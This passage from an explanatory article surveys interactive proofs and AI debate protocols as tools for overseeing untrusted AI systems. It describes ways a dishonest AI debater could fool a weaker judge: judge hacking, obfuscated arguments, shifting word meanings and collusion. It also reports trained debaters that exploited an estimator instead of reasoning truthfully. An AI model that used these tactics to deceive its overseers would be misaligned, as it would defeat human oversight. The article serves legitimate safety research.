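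The table of answers acts as the long proof, and the verifier reads only a tiny part of it. The provers might hide one false entry where the verifier is unlikely to look. To prevent this, they must extend the proof into a much larger table whose entries lie on a straight line whenever only one variable changes. The verifier tests randomly chosen lines, then uses a version of sum-check to test whether the number of errors in the proof is zero. Changing a few entries at random would not help the provers, since the method works even if a small proportion of entries are wrong.

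Separating provers accomplishes much more than separating suspects does for a detective. Two guilty suspects may have agreed on a consistent false story, and two innocent ones may remember the same dinner differently. In the mathematical version, honest provers never misremember, and provers with a false claim can pass the tests only by great luck, whatever answers they agree on beforehand.

### What the guarantee needs

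The protocols require a precisely stated claim. At the end of sum-check, the verifier has to calculate a value of the formula g herself, and no such formula exists for the claim that a defendant acted reasonably or that a policy is fair. Someone could choose a formula to represent fairness, but the proof would establish only a fact about that formula.

The verifier must also carry out her checks correctly. Zhang and colleagues note that the classical theory models her as an algorithm that never makes a mistake. A human verifier's mistakes can make an honest prover fail, as with the conference timetable, and sum-check with 100 variables gives her 101 chances to make one. People can repeat a calculation that seems wrong, but if the verifier gives the prover second chances, the protocol must be analyzed again to see how a liar could use them.

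The prover must not be able to predict the verifier's random choices. In the example with squares, she also has to keep the coin toss secret until he has answered. In Babai's version of interactive proofs, which he calls Arthur–Merlin games, the prover sees every coin toss as soon as it happens. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that this version can establish the same claims as proofs with secret coin tosses. With two provers, however, the verifier has to hide her questions to the first prover from the second.

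This kind of conviction is difficult to pass on to other people. Babai and Moran (1988) explain that the verifier must toss the coins, so a third party who reads the record has to trust that she did. If she and the prover colluded, they could have chosen the "random" numbers first and written the answers to fit, as with 59X + 23. Babai and Moran suggest using a trusted coin tosser, or a committee with at least one trustworthy member.

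Finally, the prover must be able to do the necessary computation. With 100 variables, the straightforward way to produce an honest first message is to add up about 10^30 values. A prover who cannot do this will fail to defend a true claim, although his weakness does not help him defend a false one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes an approach to AI safety based on "doubly-efficient" interactive proofs, which keep the honest prover's work manageable as well as the verifier's. Provers with limited computing power cause further problems when they argue about claims that nobody can translate into polynomials.

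### Training models to prove their answers

In 2025, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the trained model gives an answer and then has to prove to a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is correct. Soundness must hold against every possible prover, so it does not depend on the training having worked. Completeness only has to hold on average, over the kinds of question the model is likely to get. A badly trained model might therefore fail to prove many correct answers, but it would rarely get a wrong one accepted. But somebody has to write a sound verifier for each kind of problem.

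Other researchers train the verifier as well. In a prover–verifier game, one model learns to produce solutions that a weaker model can check. Early versions dealt with yes-or-no questions, and in 2024 Kirchner and colleagues applied the method to mathematical reasoning. Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) removed this tax in its experiments by dividing the job between a solver, trained only to be correct, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it.

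The paper also proves that the game is in equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing strategy alone, exactly when its translator is faithful and checkable. But a faithful translation of a wrong solution is still wrong, and the learned verifier has to detect the error. Training may also stop before reaching an equilibrium. The 2/101 bound, by contrast, holds whatever strategy the prover has learned.

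Existing language models can also play both parts without being trained for them. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses models this way to decide when a model should give its answer and when it should abstain, and acknowledges that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs "do not transfer". A language model verifying an argument may overlook a false step or reject a sound one, and choosing its questions at random would not correct these errors.

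## Two rivals before a weaker judge

For questions that sum-check cannot handle, such as whether a contract is fair or a plan is wise, Irving and colleagues proposed that an untrusted AI system should face a rival of equal ability before a human judge who is weaker than both. Their debate game goes as follows:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's.
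3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one system gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues discuss rewarding both systems when both act honestly, but the two could then collude by telling lies that sound consistent. A zero-sum prize gives each a reason to expose the other's lies. The two should also be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that its rival could not refute. Using two copies of the same system achieves this. Unlike a lawyer, neither copy has to argue for an assigned side.

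If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best way to win is to give a true answer and defend it. Training should then produce a system whose opening answers are true, so people who use it afterwards need not run the debate. But if both copies make the same mistake, neither will challenge it.

### One path through the tree

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge favours Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate should continue until one speaker sees no way to change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure sooner. This judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and then of Alaska after Alice's objection.

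The speakers have left out most of what bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the season and every other destination. All the possible arguments and replies form a tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path can settle the whole question because it is chosen by two speakers who each want to win. Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if she had one, and Bob would have named a better destination if he had one. When both play perfectly, the loser could not have won by arguing differently.

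This can make debates very short. If the judge can compare any two destinations correctly, two statements are enough to find the best destination in the world, because a debater who opens with a worse one loses to a rival who names a better one.

For the same reason, a speaker needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. Competitive debaters lose credit for points they leave unanswered, but if Alice had to answer all of Bob's points, the debate would cover many branches instead of one. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find this rule unnatural. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one may still believe the moving one. The rule also works poorly when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that speakers state their confidence in each piece, so that a rival can attack it only for overconfidence.

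### Disputing a sum by halves

Some arguments seem to be long because each step depends on the one before. Irving and colleagues shorten them by having one speaker state a result for each half of the argument and the other choose which half to dispute.

Suppose a ledger lists 1,024 payments of £50 each, so the total is £51,200. The judge has time to look up only one payment. Alice claims the total is £51,207.

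1. Alice splits her total in two. She says that the first 512 payments come to £25,600 and the last 512 to £25,607.
2. The judge checks that these figures add up to £51,207. Bob rejects the second one.
3. Alice splits the second figure into £12,800 and £12,807, and Bob again rejects the second.
4. They continue in this way with 128 payments, then 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2. After the tenth round only one payment is left, and Alice has to say that it is £57.
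5. The judge looks it up, finds £50 and decides for Bob.

Alice could have spread the extra £7 over both halves, for example by claiming £25,603 and £25,604. Both figures would have been false, and Bob could have rejected either. At least one figure must be false however she splits the total, because the true halves add up to the true total. Bob can therefore reject a false figure in every round, until Alice is defending a false claim about a single payment.

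Now suppose Alice claims the true total. She gives the true figures at each split, so whichever half Bob rejects, she has a true figure to defend. The last payment is £50, as she says. So the honest side has a winning strategy in either role.

Bob has to know which half is wrong. If he could only guess, and Alice confined her error to one payment, he would reach that payment 1 time in 1,024.

Doubling the length of the ledger adds only one round. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below 2^*n*. For *n* = 100 there are about 10^30 numbers to consider, but the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge only has to do some addition and test one number. Sum-check was equally quick, but it used random numbers to expose the lie, whereas here Bob points to it.

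### Why best play reaches PSPACE

The speakers can halve a computation in the same way as a sum. A computer with *S* bits of memory has at most 2^*S* possible states, so a computation that finishes takes at most 2^*S* steps. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob says whether the error comes before or after that point. After about *S* rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check from the rules of the machine. Since each statement describes only *S* bits, this works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

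Irving and colleagues prove the result in a more general form. A judge working alone can decide only the questions she can work out herself. With one speaker, she can also decide questions whose answer has a short proof, because the speaker can supply it. With a second speaker, she can decide whether there is a plan that withstands every objection. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the questions she can decide, and if the debate's length may grow with the size of the question, she can decide any question in PSPACE.

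The theorem assumes best play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that debate reaches a smaller class of problems if we drop this assumption and count only those whose answers a judge with limited time could verify. Irving and colleagues compare someone who watches a single debate to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can count the final score, and the result is some evidence of which moves were good, but she could not have judged the moves directly.

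Halving can also fail when a computation involves chance. If Alice simulates a thousand coin tosses and reports a thousand heads, Bob cannot point to an impossible step, because each toss could have come up heads. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a protocol in which both speakers contribute to every random choice, so that neither can control it. The protocol saves the judge the most work when small errors in the probabilities have little effect on the result.

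### Why human judgement calls for a rival

Shamir's theorem shows that a single prover can also convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE. But the sum-check protocol requires the verifier to evaluate the formula at values such as 5 and 20, even though its variables stand for false (0) and true (1). A lawyer who can say whether a clause in a contract is clear cannot say what her verdict would be if the clause's truth value were 5.

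Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. They point out that Shamir's theorem no longer holds when computations may consult a black box. Halving still works, because it ends in an ordinary question that a person can answer.

*How to Avoid Debate* accepts this reason for adding a second speaker but objects that debate requires strong assumptions. People who rely on it have to assume that the two systems are equally able, that they have the right incentives and that one of them is truthful. The paper shows that one prover is enough for some computations that use a black box, including those whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers change. The result of a majority vote among a hundred reviewers often stays the same when a few votes change, whereas one wrong payment changes the total of a ledger.

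### The 2018 image experiment

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. For the judge, they trained a neural network to recognise a digit from a few random bright pixels. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four.

In the debates, two players saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one bright pixel each. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest player won 88.9 percent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four. Irving and colleagues tried all nine wrong digits for each image and scored the liar by the one that worked best, so choosing between two digits was not necessarily easier than choosing among ten.

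The honest player won much less often when the liar did not have to commit to one digit and could win if the judge picked any wrong one. The honest player's success rate fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

It was particularly easy for a lying player to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels. An honest player could otherwise have refuted the 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

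The experiment comes close to testing best play, since both players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely. It provides little evidence about debates in words, because the players could choose pixels misleadingly but could not lie about them, and the judge was not a person.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel to the judge. In one illustration, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob replies that it is a blade of grass beside a dog. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to invent another explanation. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

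### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Halving fails if a speaker can change what a word means. Suppose the 512th of the 1,024 payments was made on 30 June, and Alice claims a total of £51,250, which is £50 too much. She says that the payments "up to 30 June" come to £25,600 and those "from 30 June" to £25,650. If Bob rejects the first figure, she says that "up to" includes 30 June, which makes the figure correct. If he rejects the second, she says that "from" includes 30 June, which makes that figure correct too. Each half looks right on its own, but together they count one payment twice.

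Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2019, when they and their colleagues at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when floating ice with an air bubble inside it melts. A dishonest debater could use "the ice" to include the air in one step of the argument and exclude it in the next. Each statement was limited to a few lines, so the honest debater struggled to explain the switch to a judge who was new to the subject.

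In 2020 they published a solution, a kind of cross-examination in which a debater questions an independent copy of the opponent. The copy has seen the argument only up to a certain point. Bob can therefore ask a copy of Alice which half the payment of 30 June belongs to before he says which half he rejects.

- If the copy says the first half, Bob rejects the second figure, which is now £50 too high.
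- If it says the second half, he rejects the first figure, which is now £50 too high.
- If it says both, he objects that the halves overlap, so their sum is not the total.

If Alice later contradicts the copy, Bob can show the judge both answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that copying a debater is easy with language models, because one can query the same model with the earlier messages removed. Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and Christiano proposed that whenever an answer surprised the opponent, human debaters go back, settle that answer and replay the debate from there.

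In theory, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, just as a second prover in a separate room does for interactive proofs. Without cross-examination, Alice has to state a computer's whole memory at the halfway point of its computation. If the memory is too large to state, she can describe it only vaguely and decide later what she meant. Cross-examination lets Bob ask copies of Alice for any single bit at any step. Their answers behave like a fixed table, as the separated provers' answers do, and if the table is wrong somewhere, Bob can lead the judge to the error.

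The theory assumes that Bob can predict how the copies will answer, which is plausible if he is the same system as Alice. It also assumes that honest speakers are consistent, but two copies of an honest system might answer an obscure or badly worded question differently. The judge would then have to tell this harmless difference from an evasion.

### How little the judge has to read

Suppose a team of experts could check a long contract by reading all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that a debate with cross-examination can settle the same question with a fixed number of human judgements, however long the contract is. One debater writes out the whole check, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge examines only that part.

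*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the fewest bits, counted across the question and the debate together, that a judge can read and still be sure of deciding correctly when the honest side plays perfectly.

Take a computation in the form of a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice claims that a circuit with a million gates gives the output 0, and she writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts this or gives the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes 20 bits because 2^20 is just over a million. She then reads three of Alice's values, one for the gate and two for its inputs, and checks whether they fit together. That makes 23 bits. In general, a circuit with *s*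 gates needs at most

log₂ *s* + 3

bits, so a circuit of two million gates needs only one bit more.

The same trick works on the judge's own job. After an ordinary debate, Alice can write out every step of the calculation by which the judge would have reached a verdict, and Bob can point to an error in it. If the question is 1,000 bits long and the judge's calculation would take 1,000^3 steps, or a billion gates, she now needs to read about 33 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of the logarithm of the question's length *n*, are enough for everything that debate can efficiently decide. They also prove the converse, that debate can efficiently decide everything for which so few bits are enough. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also gives the judge some advice that depends only on the length of the question.)

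The judge cannot do much better. If the answer may depend on any of a million bits in the question, she needs to read about 20 bits. Each bit she reads can at most double the number of places she might look, so with 19 bits she could reach only about half a million. Choosing the places at random would reduce this by at most a few bits, even if she accepted being wrong a third of the time.

These figures measure how many bits the judge reads, not how long judging takes. To use the 23 bits, a person has to understand how the circuit works and be satisfied that it computes what she wanted to know. Someone also has to produce the million values, and the theorem assumes speakers with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

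### When the judge makes mistakes

In the theorems, the judge never misreads a bit. Random misreadings would make some verdicts wrong, as with the conference timetable, but she could reduce these errors by reading each bit several times.

Systematic errors are more dangerous, because the speakers decide where she looks. Suppose one payment in the ledger is badly printed and she always reads £50 as £56. Alice can claim a total of £51,206 and keep the extra £6 in whichever half contains that payment. Bob can only trace the error to that payment, which the judge misreads, so she decides for Alice. She reads 1,023 of the 1,024 payments correctly, or 99.9 percent, and still gives the wrong verdict every time. A dishonest Bob could use the same payment to defeat a true claim. This is called judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of being right.

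Bob may argue that the last digit is a zero, and a sensible judge will look again. People are less willing to look again when they already hold an opinion. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, which helps if the judges make different mistakes but not if they share a prejudice.

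The last step may also contain ideas unfamiliar to the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. Bob replies that the lemma follows from earlier results, which Alice cannot reject because she has accepted everything before the lemma. They now disagree only about whether one statement follows from three others, all full of unfamiliar terms. A judge with some training in logic might be able to check this without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and ask whether a speaker could slip in a step that only looks logical.

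Rules can give some protection. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on single pieces of evidence. Suppose both sides accept a claim if most of the published papers support it. Alice says that two-thirds do, but no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must then be miscounted, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one if he picks from them at random. One paper that the judge always misreads would seldom save her. If she had said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one error could overturn the result, and Bob could object to the argument for that reason alone.

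Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also model human judgement as a black box whose answers count as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed human answers to vary in 2023. In their protocol, Alice might say that three-quarters of human raters would find a flaw in a certain study, and she wins the point if about three-quarters of them do. This deals with disagreement among raters, but not with a mistake that most of them make.

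The judge's mistakes may do further damage if the speakers are still learning what wins. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist without the speakers ever finding it. They construct problems on which the best learner would make *d* mistakes in total with a perfect judge. If the judge gives a wrong verdict in *k* rounds, every learner's total mistakes grow at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the best methods make roughly one mistake for each wrong label, plus a smaller number that matters less as the wrong labels add up.

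## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the ledger debate, Bob wins because he knows which half of Alice's total is false. But a debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this kept happening when people debated physics puzzles, even under improved rules. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and any safety case that relies on debate has to address it.

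Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right. Each step looks 99.9 percent likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

A reader who knows nothing else should therefore think that the argument probably contains a mistake. Bob also has a separate reason to believe that the conclusion is false, but the rules require him to choose a step to dispute. If exactly one step is wrong and he has no idea which, his objection will fail 999 times out of 1,000.

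### Why Bob cannot just say that there is an error

Bob could truthfully tell the judge that there is an error somewhere, even though he can't say where, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts this objection, no long argument can win, and if she rejects it, Alice can win with a flawed one.

Checking a few steps hardly helps, just as random checks of the conference timetable usually missed a single violated requirement. Suppose the judge thinks Alice's argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one wrong step. If the judge checks 100 of the 1,000 steps at random and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50 to about 47 percent.

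A judge who checks steps at random would learn much more if the conclusion could be false only when at least 100 of the steps were wrong than if one wrong step were enough. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust a large argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short enough or because it takes many flaws to make it fail.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, illustrates the problem. A computer can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

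Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range. If he could always tell which, he could find a factor by repeating this about a thousand times, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers. Alice can likewise say that Bob's proof that his test works must have a mistake somewhere.

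Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. Bob might convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be easy to find, but a factor of RSA-2048 would be hard to find. The judge could then treat Alice's failure to find a mistake as evidence for Bob's proof without treating Bob's failure to find a factor as evidence for Alice's claim. In the physics debates, the honest side had no such explanation. An expert may distrust a line of argument because she has solved many similar problems, but the judge can't check that.

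The honest arguments about physics were also long. In two examples, the debaters had about 30 statements after working out less than half of the argument. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a statement, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

### How to construct such an argument

A simple example from logic shows how Alice can hide an error from herself as well as from Bob. She wants to defend the claim that the Moon is made of silver. She picks a statement that neither of them can check, such as that the number of grains of sand on a certain beach is even, and claims:

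1. The number of grains is even.
2. If the number of grains is even, the Moon is made of silver.

In standard logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, but nobody knows which. It is the second if the number is even and the first if it is odd.

Alice can split each claim again. To defend a claim S, she picks another statement B that nobody can check, and asserts "if B, then S" and "if the first statement is true, then S". If S is true, both assertions are true, and if S is false, exactly one of them is false. If her original claim is false, then after ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them.

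No judge would accept grains of sand as evidence about the Moon, so in a real debate Alice needs a subclaim that sounds relevant. Barnes and Christiano suggest one that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends each of these claims in the same way. Eventually she either is defending something that happens to be true or has accumulated so many false assumptions that she can easily defend a false conclusion.

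Irving and others had already pointed out that perfect play might require too much computation. The theorem that debate can settle every question in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false half. If the debaters' computing power is limited, Barnes and Christiano think we can trust only conclusions that the same amount of computing power is enough to verify. These conclusions correspond roughly to the complexity class MA, in which an answer has a reasonably short proof that a checker can test using random choices.

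### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument in steps that people can judge. They call their method doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In the version with cross-examination, both sides receive a fixed procedure for answering the question. Alice carries it out and writes down the result of every step, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes, if any.

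An honest Bob can carry out the same procedure and look for the first place where Alice's results differ from his. If the procedure has *T* steps, his work grows only slightly faster than *T*. So if the number of steps is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, his work is polynomial too. Even if Alice has unlimited computing power, she can't use it to make his job harder. For example, she can't just assert that a huge range contains no factors, because she would have to write out the calculations that show it.

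Some procedures leave more of the planning to Alice. A researcher might ask her to devise a plan for finding out whether caffeine helps students learn, justify the plan, and then carry it out. The fixed procedure then includes checking every line of her justification. This still works if people could verify the whole written argument given enough time.

Many steps call for human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. The debaters predict what people would say, and only the disputed step goes to real people. But if people disagree, Alice can misstate many probabilities by amounts too small to notice, and the errors may add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how sensitive the procedure can be. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most

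*K* × δ

where *K* is a fixed number. Suppose a procedure asks for 1,000 judgements and accepts a claim only if all of them are favourable. If the chance of each favourable judgement falls from 100 to 99.9 percent, the chance of accepting the claim falls from 100 to 37 percent. For this procedure, *K* is about 1,000. A procedure that picks one of the 1,000 judgements at random and follows it has a *K* of 1.

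The number of human answers the judge needs for the disputed step grows with *K*², so she saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, which is about 32 for 1,000 steps. Even when *K* is 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Proofs often use larger constants than they need, but detecting very small errors in a probability does take many samples.

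The larger burden falls on Alice. If she has written a computer program, she must document how and why every part of it works. An ordinary debate lets her explain only the part that Bob disputes, which was much of its appeal.

### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice go back to explaining only one part of her argument, but changed Bob's task. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

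1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a statement that the judge can decide directly.

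Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She gets a small starting reward if her answer matches one drawn at random according to Bob's first estimate. Each later round is scored by comparing his probability for the current claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if it is in the direction she predicted, and loses if it is in the opposite direction. Later rounds count for more, and in the last one the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimates.

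Suppose a claim is true only if ten subclaims are all true, and the judge can decide any one of them. With suitable settings, the starting reward is 0.01, the comparison counts at one-tenth of its value and the judge's verdict counts in full. Alice's rewards are then:

| Situation | Starting reward | Comparison | Judge's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true, and both sides say so. | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
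| The claim is true, but Bob says that it is false and that one unknown subclaim is to blame. | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The claim is true, but Bob says that it is false while admitting that all ten subclaims are true. | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The claim is false, Alice says it is true, and neither side can find the false subclaim. | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 on average |

In the second row, Bob gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice knows that all of them are true, so she picks any one and says that 90 percent is too low. The judge agrees, and Alice gains 0.10, the difference between 90 and 100 percent.

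In the last row, Bob gives the same estimates, but now they are honest. If Alice says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.10 nine times out of ten and loses 0.90 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She would have earned 0.01 by admitting that the claim was false. Bob has defeated her argument without finding the error. He only had to say that there was one error, equally likely to be in any of the ten places.

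Bob has to estimate combinations of subclaims because, if he treated the ten as independent, his estimates would imply a 35 percent chance that all of them were true. That would contradict his statement that the claim was false.

### The price of a fragile argument

In the second row of the table, Bob lied completely about the main claim but was wrong by only 10 percentage points about each subclaim. With 1,000 subclaims, he would have been wrong by only 0.1 points about each, and Alice would have gained very little by exposing him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly, the conclusion changes with probability at most

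ρ × ε

Bob can arrange the errors however he likes, as he did when he made exactly one of the ten subclaims false. When all *q* subclaims must be true, ρ is *q*. In the earlier example, the conclusion depends on whether a majority of published papers support it, and two-thirds do. There, ρ is only 4, however many papers there are.

The rewards also depend on ρ. If Alice breaks a claim down *d* times, honesty guarantees her an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). If ρ is 10 and she breaks the claim down three times, that minimum is one ten-thousandth, so training would have to detect a very small advantage.

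An honest Alice may lose even though she is right if her only argument is unstable. A dishonest Alice still gains almost nothing from an unstable argument, because the proof that Bob can defeat her does not assume stability. The rules can therefore reject some sound arguments, but they are designed that way to avoid accepting false ones.

The computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by constructing him through repeated corrections, but nobody could make these corrections because each one requires the true answers. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy depends on which Alice he faces. The first version of the main theorem, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly, and three additional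 authors later found and corrected the error.

### Choosing a subclaim at random

The 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, the source of the published papers example, removes several of these limits. Bob no longer estimates anything. Unless he can show that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on single subclaims, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument. He does not need to know whether any of the subclaims is right.

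If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. She must then break that subclaim down, and he picks again. After *d* rounds, he catches her with a probability of at least

1/ρ^*d*

Suppose an argument has three levels, with 99 subclaims under each claim and a ρ of 4. Checking every statement at the bottom would take 970,299 judgements. A single debate catches a false conclusion at least 1 time in 64, and 300 debates catch it more than 99 percent of the time.

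The method saves nothing when every step is essential. With three levels of ten necessary subclaims, ρ is 10, and a single debate may catch the lie only 1 time in 1,000. After 1,000 debates, Alice would still have a 37 percent chance of escaping detection.

Unlike the prover-estimator rules, these work for each individual question, and Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice. But the number of debates still grows with ρ^*d*. Li and colleagues prove that the protocol is "instance-optimal", meaning that no method that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can do substantially better on the same argument. To be right 90 percent of the time, the judge and an honest Bob together need at least 0.8 × ρ^*d* answers, or 800 in the example with 1,000 essential steps. This total includes answers that Bob looks up or predicts. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge may need to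 answer a question about just one step, but only because Bob has already worked through all of them.

### Do ordinary questions have stable arguments?

The single-prover method in *How to Avoid Debate* needs a condition similar to stability, and the paper defends stability as natural. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every one of their answers is not worth much. The paper suggests adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional slips, but it doesn't make a long chain of reasoning stable. If five people judge each of 1,000 essential steps, three wrong answers out of 5,000 can still reverse the result if they fall on the same step.

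Mathematical proofs are usually fragile, since one false step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. But many practical questions also have fragile answers. A computer system is secure only if none of its parts lets an intruder in, and nobody can write a formal proof about how its staff will behave.

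Questions about evidence are more promising. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence for the truth. They leave open how often there is enough such evidence, and whether a judge could tell that it was independent. Ten papers that seem independent may all use the same survey, so one mistake in the survey could invalidate them all.

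In a comment on a post about prover-estimator debate, Barnes writes that the method does not solve the examples she and Christiano used to introduce the problem. They wanted a judge to be able to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, not just avoid being fooled by rejecting both. She also thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. If so, some of the physics questions may have had stable arguments that nobody tried.

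Alice must also be able to answer the subclaims she uses. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check. A doctor may recognise a disease from long experience without being able to break her diagnosis into steps. An AI system that has learned from a lot of data may be in the same position.

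In prover-estimator debate, Bob must know roughly what Alice knows. Irving says in the discussion of the post that a stronger or very different model in Alice's role may be able to make arguments Bob can't defend against. Li and colleagues' protocol avoids this difficulty by making random choices, but Bob must still understand how the subclaims support the conclusion.

None of these protocols protects against mistakes that most judges share. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine what else the exchange leads the judge to believe.

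Finally, training may not produce the strategies that the theorems describe. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, to play the prover and the estimator on questions about long reading passages. Larger models stood in for the human judge. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or made uninformative statements instead of learning to reason truthfully.

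Guan and Hou argue that the model's size was not the only cause, and that training did not reliably lead to the behaviour the theory rewards. Their experiment is weak evidence for this broader conclusion. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained it to make accurate estimates, whereas the theory rewards it only for keeping the prover's reward low. Training a larger model on the original payoffs would be a better test, especially on questions known to have stable arguments.

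## What interested parties choose to reveal

A speaker can mislead a judge by leaving things out, without saying anything false. Economists study this with persuasion games, in which speakers may withhold evidence but cannot forge it. The focus is on which facts self-interested people will show a decision-maker, and long chains of reasoning are set aside.

### Why a sceptical buyer learns everything

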